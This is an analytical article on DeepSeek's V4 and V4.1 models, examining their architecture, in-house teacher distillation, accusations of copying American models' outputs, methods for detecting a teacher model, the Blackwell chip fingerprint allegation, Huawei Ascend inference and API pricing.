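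### What the engineering says about copying

DeepSeek published the model's equations, settings, weights and working code for running it, and other developers have built on them. Liu and Li, who work at Baidu and Fudan University, adapted V4-Flash to a technique in which a small model guesses several next tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. They had the small model propose a branching tree of guesses, which raised output by up to about 18.5% compared with a single line of guesses.

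The hard part of Liu and Li's work was handling V4's compression. Two branches that start with the same words soon diverge, so V4 merges their tokens into different compressed entries. Liu and Li had to keep these entries separate until the model accepted one branch, and write separate update schedules for the layers that merge 4 tokens and those that merge 128. Those steps would have made little sense if the released model did not work as DeepSeek describes.

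DeepSeek could not have obtained this design through distillation. A developer sets the number of layers, the experts and the compression rates in code, and training on text changes only the weights. Claude's answer to a coding problem doesn't reveal how Anthropic designed Claude's attention, and a model trained on a billion such answers would keep the architecture its developer gave it. Engineers could ask a rival's model for help with their code, but they would still have to know what they wanted to build.

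V4 also borrows from other groups' published research. DeepSeek credits OpenAI's public work for the way V4 caps extreme values, and it trained most of the model with Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) that outside researchers described in 2024. It also modified a published idea called hyper-connections, which widens the path that carries information from layer to layer. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many layers this way. In its version, the matrix that mixes the widened path has no negative numbers, and each row and column adds up to one, so the mixing cannot amplify the signal.

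This evidence addresses part of Kratsios's charge about cheap foreign products. V4's architecture is a good explanation for its low running costs on long texts, and it does not come from other models' outputs. But it does not explain how V4 learned to write code or solve problems, because a developer can train an efficient architecture on another model's outputs.

### Releases since April

On July 31, DeepSeek put the official version of V4-Flash into public beta. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) reports that it far exceeded the V4-Pro preview on tests of agent work. *DeepSeek：DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式版API上线公测 DeepSeek-V4-Pro正式版将会尽快发布*, a news item from the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, says the model had the same structure and size as in April and that DeepSeek had redone only the post-training. If DeepSeek's results are right, three months of work on post-training lifted the small model above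 the preview of a model more than five times its size. That matters more to the distillation dispute than the architecture does, because another model's answers would be most useful in post-training.

V4-Pro left preview on August 13, when DeepSeek (2026) announced an official version with stronger agent abilities. On September 10, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, which also takes images as input, and said that tests by several parties put it ahead of V4-Pro in performance, speed and cost. The company retired V4-Flash immediately and announced that from September 14 it would answer requests for V4-Pro with the new model until a V4.1-Pro was ready. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reported that the weights are again public under the MIT licence. Anyone with a copy of V4-Pro or its successor can therefore keep running it.

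Despite its name, V4.1-Flash is nearly twice the size of V4-Flash, with 552 billion parameters in its main network and training on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes several changes to the attention design:

- The 40 layers form two halves. The upper half builds its compressed entries from the final output of the lower half, so most of the user's text has to pass through only the lower half. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads and 16 billion when it writes.
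- DeepSeek dropped HCA. All but two layers use a revised CSA, in which some layers reuse the entries of an earlier layer, and some reuse its selection as well.
- In the upper half, an early indexer picks a pool of candidates and later indexers score only that pool. This reduces the scoring work that dominates a CSA layer in V4-Pro.
- The main entries in the cache take four bits per number.

Together these changes reduce the cache to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's, so a million tokens fit into less than 1 GB, not counting the small fixed-size window of recent tokens. When the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the computation for each new token rises by only a quarter. DeepSeek promised in April to simplify the architecture, and the revised attention partly does that. The sequence from V3.2's selective reading to V4's merging and V4.1's sharing between layers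 also looks like one group of engineers working on the same bottleneck over several models.

DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on October 17. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from vLLM, an open-source project for running such models, calls the update minor. As of late November, DeepSeek's list of releases did not include V4.1-Pro. On November 8, *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, reported that DeepSeek had begun limited tests of V4.1-Pro. The main evidence was that the model then answering as V4-Pro passed 32 of one developer's 50 private tasks, compared with 24 for the August version. The developer may have been testing V4.1-Flash, since DeepSeek had said in September that it would answer V4-Pro requests with that model.

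## The teacher models described in DeepSeek's own report

*DeepSeek-V4*, the technical report DeepSeek published with the models, says the company distilled "more than ten teacher models" into the final one. The report appeared a day after Kratsios's memo, and some writers took the sentence for a confession. Daily AI Bites' *US-China AI War Escalates* (2026) said V4 had learned from the outputs of ten teachers, "most of them American". Another article on the site, *CHINA'S DEEPSEEK V4 IS HERE*, identified two of them as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

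DeepSeek mentions those two models only as competitors on benchmarks. It writes that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second article quotes the first half of that comparison as if it were a list of teachers. DeepSeek says the teachers are models it trained itself from its own base model. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the process correctly.

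### How DeepSeek made the teachers

DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several domains, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist started from the pre-trained base model and went through two stages of training.

The first was fine-tuning on what DeepSeek calls "high-quality, domain-specific data". The second was reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, the training program scores them, and answers that score above the group's average become more likely. If two of four attempts at a mathematics problem are right, the model becomes more likely to use the working in those two. If all four are right, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

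Rules or test cases can score mathematics and code. For tasks without a clear right answer, such as an essay, DeepSeek had the model in training grade the attempts against written criteria, and trained its grading by reinforcement learning as well. DeepSeek says this took only a small set of human annotations. A developer whose own model grades well has less need of Claude, which Anthropic alleged DeepSeek had used to grade answers. But DeepSeek does not say who or what wrote the grading criteria.

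DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for V4's three levels of reasoning effort, with different limits on the length of their reasoning. DeepSeek does not list the teachers, but four domains at three levels each would make at least twelve.

The last step was to combine the specialists. For V3.2, DeepSeek included a stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, it replaced that stage with on-policy distillation because it found that both mixed training and averaging the specialists' weights often make the combined model worse than the specialists.

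### How a teacher corrects the student

In the kind of distillation that OpenAI and Anthropic complain about, the student learns to reproduce text that the teacher generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets corrections for its own mistakes, which a fixed collection of the teacher's answers might never include.

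DeepSeek measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the student gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the teacher gives it *q*(*v*), the divergence is

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ *p*(*v*) · ln(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree completely. The quantity that DeepSeek minimises is a weighted sum over all the teachers:

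loss = *w*₁ · KL(student ‖ teacher₁) + *w*₂ · KL(student ‖ teacher₂) + …

The weights *w* reflect how important each specialist is. DeepSeek intends the student to learn mainly from the specialist that fits the task, such as the mathematics specialist for mathematics problems.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and the student had just written "The journey takes 95".

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the divergence |
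|---|---|---|---|
| minutes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.236 |
| min | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.139 |
| hours | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.097 |

The divergence is about 0.097 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Training lowers it by making "minutes" less probable and "min" more probable.

It takes less computation to look only at the token the student happened to write. In this example the estimate would be 0.336 if the student wrote "minutes", −0.693 if it wrote "min" and 0 if it wrote "hours". Over many attempts the estimates average 0.097, but each one alone is far off. DeepSeek says that this noise often makes training unstable, so at every position it compares the probabilities of all the tokens in V4's vocabulary, of which there are about 128,000. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats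 V4 as a case study of this choice, and suggests that ignoring the alternative tokens may do more damage when a developer merges many specialists than when one teacher corrects short answers.

### Why the teachers cannot be closed American models

Discussing distillation in general, Lambert pointed out that commercial services do not expose the full probabilities behind a model's text. Even a service that returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens would leave out more than 99.9% of V4's vocabulary.

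DeepSeek also needed access to each teacher's internals. Storing 128,000 probabilities per token for every teacher would take too much space, so DeepSeek saved the teacher's last hidden state instead, which is the list of numbers that a final component, the prediction head, uses to compute the probabilities. In a model with V4-Pro's dimensions, the list has 7,168 numbers, about an eighteenth as many. During training, DeepSeek loaded each teacher's prediction head and recomputed the probabilities from the saved states. It kept the complete weights of all the teachers in its own storage and prepared both the teachers and the student to run with four-bit parameters. OpenAI and Google don't give customers the hidden states, prediction heads or weights of their closed models.

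The formula compares the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the same token, so both models must also split text into the same units. DeepSeek's specialists do this because they share a base model, but GPT's and Gemini's vocabularies would not match the student's.

Stolen weights would remove some of these obstacles, but the American accusation is about model outputs. DeepSeek could also get hidden states from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, though the vocabularies would still differ. DeepSeek's report describes only its own specialist models as teachers.

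All of this relies on DeepSeek's own account, and the published weights don't reveal which models served as teachers. A reader could reasonably distrust that account, but it is also the two articles' only source for the ten teachers. A reader who rejects it has no reason left to believe that any of the teachers were American models.

### Where American models' text could have entered

The fact that DeepSeek trained its own teacher models does not clear it of the wider accusation, because those specialist models also had to learn from data. DeepSeek describes their training but does not say who or what wrote the fine-tuning data.

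The exchanges alleged by Anthropic and OpenAI would most plausibly have affected V4 through the fine-tuning data for a specialist model. For example, if an engineer had put Claude's solutions to thousands of word problems into the mathematics specialist's fine-tuning set, the specialist would have learned to work in small steps as Claude does. Reinforcement learning would then have strengthened whatever led to right answers, and on-policy distillation would have passed the result on to V4. Every teacher in the final stage would still have been DeepSeek's own model.

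Such text could also reach the specialists without anyone at DeepSeek opening a disguised account. A contractor paid to write example answers might use ChatGPT for some of them. Researchers publish collections of answers generated by other companies' models, and anyone can run GPT-OSS and save its outputs. Whether these cases break any rules depends on the applicable terms, but in all of them V4 would have learned from an American model's outputs.

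Text from American models could also have reached V4 through pre-training. DeepSeek used a filter against mass-produced web pages, but it is unlikely to have caught every ChatGPT answer pasted into a forum, so some of this text almost certainly remained. In a later phase of pre-training, DeepSeek also added records of agents at work, to improve V4's coding. Models write much of the text in such records, and DeepSeek does not say which models its agents ran on. If they were American, V4 could have learned more from these records than from scattered forum posts.

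### DeepSeek's denials

DeepSeek's public denials concern earlier models. It has denied intentionally training V3 on synthetic data from OpenAI and has also responded to the accusation about R1.

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In its replies to the reviewers, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model had been trained on text from the web, which would have included any AI-written text already there.

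This denial directly contradicts the main suspicion about R1, that DeepSeek had trained it on o1's step-by-step answers. Peer reviewers could not confirm the denial because DeepSeek has not published R1's training data. The denial also covers only reasoning examples from one company. It doesn't cover Claude or the use of an outside model as a grader, and it came seven months before V4. DeepSeek neither repeats nor withdraws it when describing how it trained V4's specialists.

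### Detecting a teacher from its student

Outsiders can look for traces of a teacher in a finished model even when its developer keeps the data private. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a suspected student predicts the answers of various possible teachers. Nearly all the researchers work at the University of California, Berkeley, or the University of Southern California. One works at OpenAI, which also supported the research with a gift.

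A model may predict a teacher's answers well simply because those answers are easy to predict. Rawat and colleagues therefore compared the suspected student with an earlier model from the same line. Their score for a teacher is

score = (average of −log *p* under the earlier model) − (average of −log *p* under the suspected student),

where *p* is the probability each model gives to a token in the teacher's answer. Suppose the earlier model averages 1.2 on teacher A's answers and the student averages 0.9. On teacher B's answers, the averages are 0.8 and 0.7. The student still predicts B's text better, but it has improved by 0.3 on A and only 0.1 on B, so the method picks A.

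Rawat and colleagues tried this on 19 small models that they had distilled from three teachers. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. In a further test on a small Qwen model, 32 training examples were enough to make the teacher recognisable. The method also worked on seven publicly released models known to have been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this time with ten candidates.

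Deciding whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher is harder. It requires a cut-off score, and a cut-off that works for one teacher may be wrong for another. Cut-offs from experiments that included the teacher in question gave the right answer in 83% of the controlled cases, compared with 61% when that teacher was left out.

Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem in the DeepSeek dispute. When Rawat and colleagues gave the method only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, it failed to identify R1 in any of the seven models. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so the method is least reliable for the kind of teacher DeepSeek allegedly used. The method also assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training, but V4 had more than ten in that stage, and any text from American models in its fine-tuning data would have come earlier.

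Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to R1 itself, using an older 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the reference. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidates. In a second test, the researchers checked for o1's tendency to use unusual characters outside the basic English set. R1 scored 0.937, compared with 0.057 to 0.073 for models they had deliberately trained on o1's answers.

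R1's score is more than ten times higher than that of o1's known students, which suggests that something besides distillation affected the measurement. The reference model is a likely cause, because it was much older and smaller than R1 and differed from it in many ways unrelated to o1. Rawat and colleagues call these results a preliminary exploration and do not claim that DeepSeek distilled o1.

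Another method, SCOUT, works from text alone, without probabilities, weights or earlier versions. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested it on models that other groups had built from R1 distillations by further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or training on human preferences. SCOUT picked the documented teacher in every case. Traces of a teacher can evidently survive some later training, although SCOUT's developers warn that such training may alter them. This is relevant to V4 because reinforcement learning and the merging of specialists would have followed any fine-tuning on text from American models.

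### A test of V4-Pro's writing

In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested V4-Pro. The researchers, at the South Korean university KAIST, developed a method called ATLAS to identify which family of models wrote a text.

ATLAS uses a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose own weights stay fixed. Ko and colleagues trained three add-ons for it, one each on texts by GPT, Claude and Gemini. Each add-on makes the model better at predicting text from the family it was trained on. For each new text, ATLAS measures how much each add-on improves the prediction over the unmodified model. It adjusts the three figures to a common scale, using texts from two unrelated families, and picks the family with the highest result.

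To check that this works on distilled models, Ko and colleagues tested six public models whose makers had named the teacher, two for each family. Each model answered 1,997 prompts for news stories, encyclopedia entries, academic prose and product reviews. ATLAS assigned between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to the true teacher's family. The researchers then tested widely used models whose teachers, if any, are unknown.

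| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini | No add-on helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, distilled from GPT-5.2 | 93.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled from GPT-5 | 87.3% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.5% | 27.8% | 30.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
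| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| K-EXAONE-2.0 (LG) | 72.6% | 26.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Falcon3-7B | 40.6% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% |

The three family columns add up to about 100% because ATLAS always assigns a family, even when the fit is poor. The last column gives the share of texts that the unmodified model predicted at least as well as every add-on did.

By this measure, V4-Pro writes as much like GPT as models known to have learned from GPT. Texts from its predecessor, V3.2, were spread fairly evenly over the three families. The results fit the companies' accusations fairly well. Anthropic attributed millions of exchanges to Moonshot and MiniMax, and the models listed here from both companies resemble Claude. It attributed few to DeepSeek, which OpenAI had accused separately, and V4-Pro resembles GPT. The fit is imperfect, because GLM-5.2, from a Chinese developer that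 Anthropic did not name in February, matched Claude in 84.7% of its texts, and the newer MiniMax-M3 leaned slightly towards GPT.

Ko and colleagues do not assume that V4-Pro had an American teacher, and resemblance alone can't establish it. Grok 4.7 scored even higher than V4-Pro for GPT, but Musk answered "Partly" in court about whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, so Grok's score could be a false alarm or a correct detection. Four South Korean models with no reported teacher were also closest to GPT, at 59% to 73%, so many recent models may resemble GPT for reasons other than deliberate distillation. V4-Pro scored well above them. The only comparison models without reported distillation from the three families, Falcon3-7B and Granite-3.0-8B, are far smaller than V4-Pro. The study lacks a large, recent model known to have learned nothing from GPT, and it might be impossible to find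 one.

The most informative result is that the share more than doubled from V3.2 to V4. The likeliest explanation seems to be that V4 was trained on more GPT-written text at some stage. ChatGPT text on the web could explain some likeness in both models, but it does not easily explain the increase, especially as DeepSeek says it filtered out mass-produced machine text. However, newer web pages may contain more of ChatGPT's writing, and DeepSeek also changed its post-training. ATLAS cannot show whether any such text came from OpenAI's API, a public collection or GPT-OSS.

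The result also doesn't show how much V4 gained from it. Ko and colleagues compared short pieces of prose, and where a distilled model wrote out its reasoning, they scored only the final answer. The accusations are mainly about reasoning, coding and work as an agent. In the experiment by Rawat and colleagues, 32 examples were enough for a model to pick up a teacher's style, and a model can do this without gaining much of the teacher's ability. Ko and colleagues also published in October and used V4-Pro through an outside hosting company, so they may have tested the official August 13 version rather than the April preview.

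## Huawei chips and the allegation of smuggled Nvidia processors

American officials have accused DeepSeek of depending on American hardware as well as on American models' outputs. Two months before V4's launch, an American official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US export controls bar from shipment to China. This could be true even though V4 launched with support for Huawei's Ascend chips, a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, because a company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another. The Huawei support suggested to many readers that DeepSeek no longer needed American chips.

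### Training a model and running it

Inference means running a finished model to answer users' prompts. V4-Pro needs roughly 100 billion arithmetic operations for each token it writes, or about two per active parameter, leaving out attention. Training needs about three times as many operations per token because the program also has to work out how to change the weights. Training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens therefore took about 10²⁵ operations, as many as it would need to write 100 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each.

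Training is also harder to organise than inference. A company can serve its users from many separate groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model, and if one group fails the others carry on. In training, thousands of chips work on the same weights and must exchange results constantly, so one fault can hold up the whole run. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded at inference but struggled with training.

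### Running V4 on Ascend chips

On the day of V4's release, Huawei said that its supernode based on Ascend 950 chips would fully support the new models, Reuters reported in *Huawei Ascend supernode to support Deepseek V4* (Pan, Baptista and Master, 2026). A supernode links many chips closely enough for them to work as one machine. V4-Pro needs this kind of linking because its 865 GB of weights alone would fill more than six chips like the Ascend 950PR that Shan and Patel (2026) tested in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, which has 128 GiB of memory. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* specifies that Huawei had adapted its supernodes for V4 inference, and Huawei's statement did not cover training.

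DeepSeek worked with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon to optimise V4 for their hardware but gave Nvidia and AMD no early access, according to a Reuters report, based partly on The Information, cited in The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'*. AI companies normally give the big chipmakers a new model in advance so that it runs well at launch, and DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers (Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Ditches Nvidia, AMD for V4 Launch*). Withholding early access had little practical effect, since Nvidia published a guide to running V4 on its Blackwell chips at the launch.

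DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, supports the claim about Ascend in one sentence, where the company writes that it validated a communication scheme on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. In mixture-of-experts models, the experts are spread across many chips, which can sit idle while tokens and results move between them. To reduce this waiting, DeepSeek divides the experts into waves and sends the tokens for the next wave while the current one computes.

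The waiting disappears if the links between chips are fast enough for the amount of computation. For each token it sends to an expert, V4-Pro moves about 21,500 bytes and performs about 132 million operations, or 6,144 operations per byte. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs a link of about 163 GB per second, and a faster link would not speed it up. DeepSeek reports that the scheme makes inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in ordinary use and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as reinforcement learning, where the model has to write many attempts quickly. DeepSeek does not give separate figures for Ascend.

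Those attempts are part of training but consist of inference, so DeepSeek could have used Ascend chips for them and Nvidia chips for the rest of training, though it does not say that it did.

### Which chips trained V4

DeepSeek does not disclose in its technical report which chips it used to train V4. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy in the Biden administration, finds this notable because DeepSeek named the chips in its V3 paper (Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*). *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, *Fortune*, 2026) reports that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train V4, but the technical report contains no such statement.

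Later events make it unlikely that DeepSeek trained V4 mainly on Ascend chips. In June, the Shenzhen government announced that a team from Huawei and three research institutes had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, updating all of its parameters. Feng called this a major step for Chinese hardware. The team started from DeepSeek's published model, so it did not have to repeat pre-training, which is a much larger job. In November, the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily reported, citing industry sources, that DeepSeek plans to train its next generation, V5, on Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). According to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, that could extend the partnership from inference to full training. This suggests that DeepSeek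 had not already fully trained V4 on Ascend chips.

### The Blackwell allegation

The first press report came in December 2025, when The Information, citing unnamed sources, wrote that DeepSeek was developing a model with Blackwell chips that had reached China through countries where Nvidia may sell them (Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025)).

On February 23, 2026, the day Anthropic published its figures, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the government expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal them. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's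 best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official expected the model to be released as soon as the following week. V4 was released two months later than that, but McGuire and others have understood the claim to be about V4.

Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. In the statement Reuters quoted, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "expansive use of export controls" and to the politicisation of trade, but did not say whether DeepSeek had the chips.

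For almost nine months, the public had only claims from unnamed people. On November 12, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published technical evidence from the models' weights in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

The method relies on the random numbers that serve as a model's weights before training. A program calculates them from a starting value called a seed, and the chip divides this work among many parallel threads. The number of threads depends on the type of chip, so the same seed can produce different starting weights on a Blackwell chip than on its predecessor, Hopper. Training changes the weights, but traces of the original numbers survive. DePue's group searched for the combination of seed and thread count that best reproduced those traces.

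Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. The researchers confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for two of the six, V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

This is much better evidence than an anonymous statement, because anyone with the published weights and the right chips can try to repeat it. If DeepSeek tried to remove the signs of American hardware, it missed this one. But Owen (2026) points out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the result depends on a single inferred number, the thread count, and that the group ruled out an AMD chip as the explanation for only one model. Unemployment Labs also says the fingerprint supports "without proving" the inference that Blackwell chips were used for training as well. That inference seems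 reasonable, since a developer would normally create the starting weights on the machines it will train on.

The fingerprint does not show where the chips were, because a model that DeepSeek started on rented chips in a foreign data centre would carry the same traces. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that Blackwell chips reach China "physically or virtually". Remote use is common. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's computing power for AI. It is now likely that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips to make at least V4-Flash, but the claim that they were smuggled into China still rests on the official and on The Information's sources.

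Pressure has since shifted to Nvidia. On November 17, McGuire and 14 others asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips to China (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026)). On December 1, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told American lawmakers in a closed hearing that the company complies with export law, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026).

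### DeepSeek's shortage of computing power

When DeepSeek released V4, it warned that it could serve only a limited volume of requests until Ascend 950PR supernodes "ship at scale" in the second half of 2026 (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*). Gordon reported that DeepSeek expected to cut V4-Pro's price once Huawei made more of the chips. McGuire makes the stronger claim that DeepSeek "cannot serve" V4-Pro to most customers. DeepSeek disclosed the shortage even though it had commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

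DeepSeek probably eased the problem when it replaced V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash in September, because the newer model uses between a sixth and a third as many parameters per token, so each chip can process more tokens. But the company also doubled its prices at peak hours (TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026)), which suggests that capacity is still tight at those times.

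DeepSeek now runs more of its work on Huawei hardware. On September 30, it released Ascend versions of several of its software libraries. On December 1, it published DeepInfer, the program it uses to run V4.1-Flash, and said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial customer traffic. Over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of a reply was 277 milliseconds, and replies then arrived at roughly 138 tokens per second (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)).

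Those are good speeds for a commercial service, though DeepSeek chose the two hours. Most of the input was already in the cache, so the short wait is little evidence of how quickly the system reads a new document of that length. DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic runs on Ascend. DeepInfer also supports Blackwell, which could mean DeepSeek runs part of its service on Blackwell chips, but the feature is equally useful to customers outside China who can buy them legally.

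### What V4 says about export controls

McGuire argues that V4 shows export controls are working. DeepSeek puts V4 three to six months behind the best American models, which McGuire considers broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve its largest model widely, and it apparently still needed American chips for training. McGuire wants Washington to close the remaining loopholes and expects that doing so would extend the American lead to years.

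The shortage is the best evidence for this view, because the information comes from DeepSeek and concerns exactly what the controls are meant to restrict. The performance gap is weaker evidence, since money, data and staff also affect how good a model is. The Blackwell allegation complicates McGuire's argument. If DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled chips, the controls made chips scarcer and harder to get but did not keep the most advanced ones from one of the companies Washington worries about most.

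Others see V4 as a sign that China's dependence on American chips is shrinking. Huang warned shortly before the release that "the day that DeepSeek comes out on Huawei first" would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States. Huang and David Sacks have argued that selling American chips to China gives companies like Huawei less reason to catch up. Chu, writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the analyst Liu Dingding as saying that Nvidia must now get the restrictions on its sales eased or lower its prices to compete. Nvidia and Beijing both have a stake in this debate, since Nvidia wants to sell more chips in China and Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese ones.

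Still, DeepInfer is stronger evidence for their view than anything available in April, when Huawei had promised support but DeepSeek was still waiting for the machines. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027. They also write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", and that only a fraction of Ascend 950 chips meet the target specification, so Huawei sells many weaker variants.

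The two camps are mostly describing different work, one inference and the other training. DeepSeek now depends less on Nvidia for inference, because it has a working service on Chinese chips. V4 seems to have needed American hardware for training, and there will be no good evidence that this has changed until DeepSeek trains a large model from scratch on Ascend chips.

### Why the chip allegation and the distillation charge are separate

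The official who made the Blackwell allegation told Reuters in the same conversation that the model had probably also relied on distillation from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. McGuire lists both as signs of DeepSeek's dependence on American technology. They are separate accusations, since the first concerns hardware and the second concerns training text.

A developer can use Blackwell chips to train a model on web pages, Claude's answers or both. The model would learn much the same thing from Claude's answers on Ascend chips, or on older Nvidia chips that DeepSeek had bought legally. The fingerprint in V4-Flash comes from random numbers set before training began, so it is not evidence of where the training text came from. V4-Pro's resemblance to GPT is likewise not evidence of which chips DeepSeek used.

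The accusations also involve different rules and evidence. Investigators would need to trace the chips through sales and shipping records to show that DeepSeek broke export law. To show that it distilled Claude or GPT against their terms, they would need account logs from the American companies, and they would need DeepSeek's training data to connect those logs to V4.

Confirmation that the chips were in Inner Mongolia would make the official a more credible source overall, but it would add little on distillation, where the official was already less definite. Using answers from another company's model saves a developer some of the computation it would need to produce good examples itself, so DeepSeek could have had less need of Claude if it had plenty of Blackwell chips.

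## V4's prices and what explains them

V4's low price helped link it to the distillation accusations, because Kratsios had warned of cheap foreign products built by distillation. DeepSeek cut the price to a quarter of its starting level within days, then in August raised it back to roughly that starting level during busy hours.

### What DeepSeek has charged

DeepSeek bills API customers by the token, at three rates. Output, the text the model writes, costs the most. New input costs less because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. Cached input, which is text the customer sent in an earlier request, costs the least because DeepSeek still has its entries in the KV cache and the model doesn't have to process it again. AI agents use a lot of cached input because they resend the record of their work at every step.

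At launch, according to Willison, who took the figures from DeepSeek's price page, V4-Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million tokens of output. V4-Flash cost $0.14 and $0.28. These are the prices since then, in dollars per million tokens:

| From | V4-Pro: cached / new / output | V4-Flash: cached / new / output |
|---|---|---|
| April 24 | 0.145 / 1.74 / 3.48 | 0.028 / 0.14 / 0.28 |
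| Late April | 0.0036 / 0.435 / 0.87 | 0.0028 / 0.14 / 0.28 |
| August 16, peak hours | 0.044 / 1.32 / 3.96 | 0.014 / 0.44 / 1.32 |
| August 16, other hours | 0.022 / 0.66 / 1.98 | 0.007 / 0.22 / 0.66 |
| September 10, peak hours | unchanged | 0.006 / 0.30 / 1.20 (V4.1-Flash) |
| September 10, other hours | unchanged | 0.003 / 0.15 / 0.60 (V4.1-Flash) |

Quartz (2026) reported that in April DeepSeek was taking 75% off V4-Pro until May 5 and had cut the price of cached input for all its models to a tenth of what it had been. DeepSeek then extended the V4-Pro discount to May 31. On May 22 it announced that the discounted price would become standard, and the summer version of its price page, *Models & Pricing*, lists it that way.

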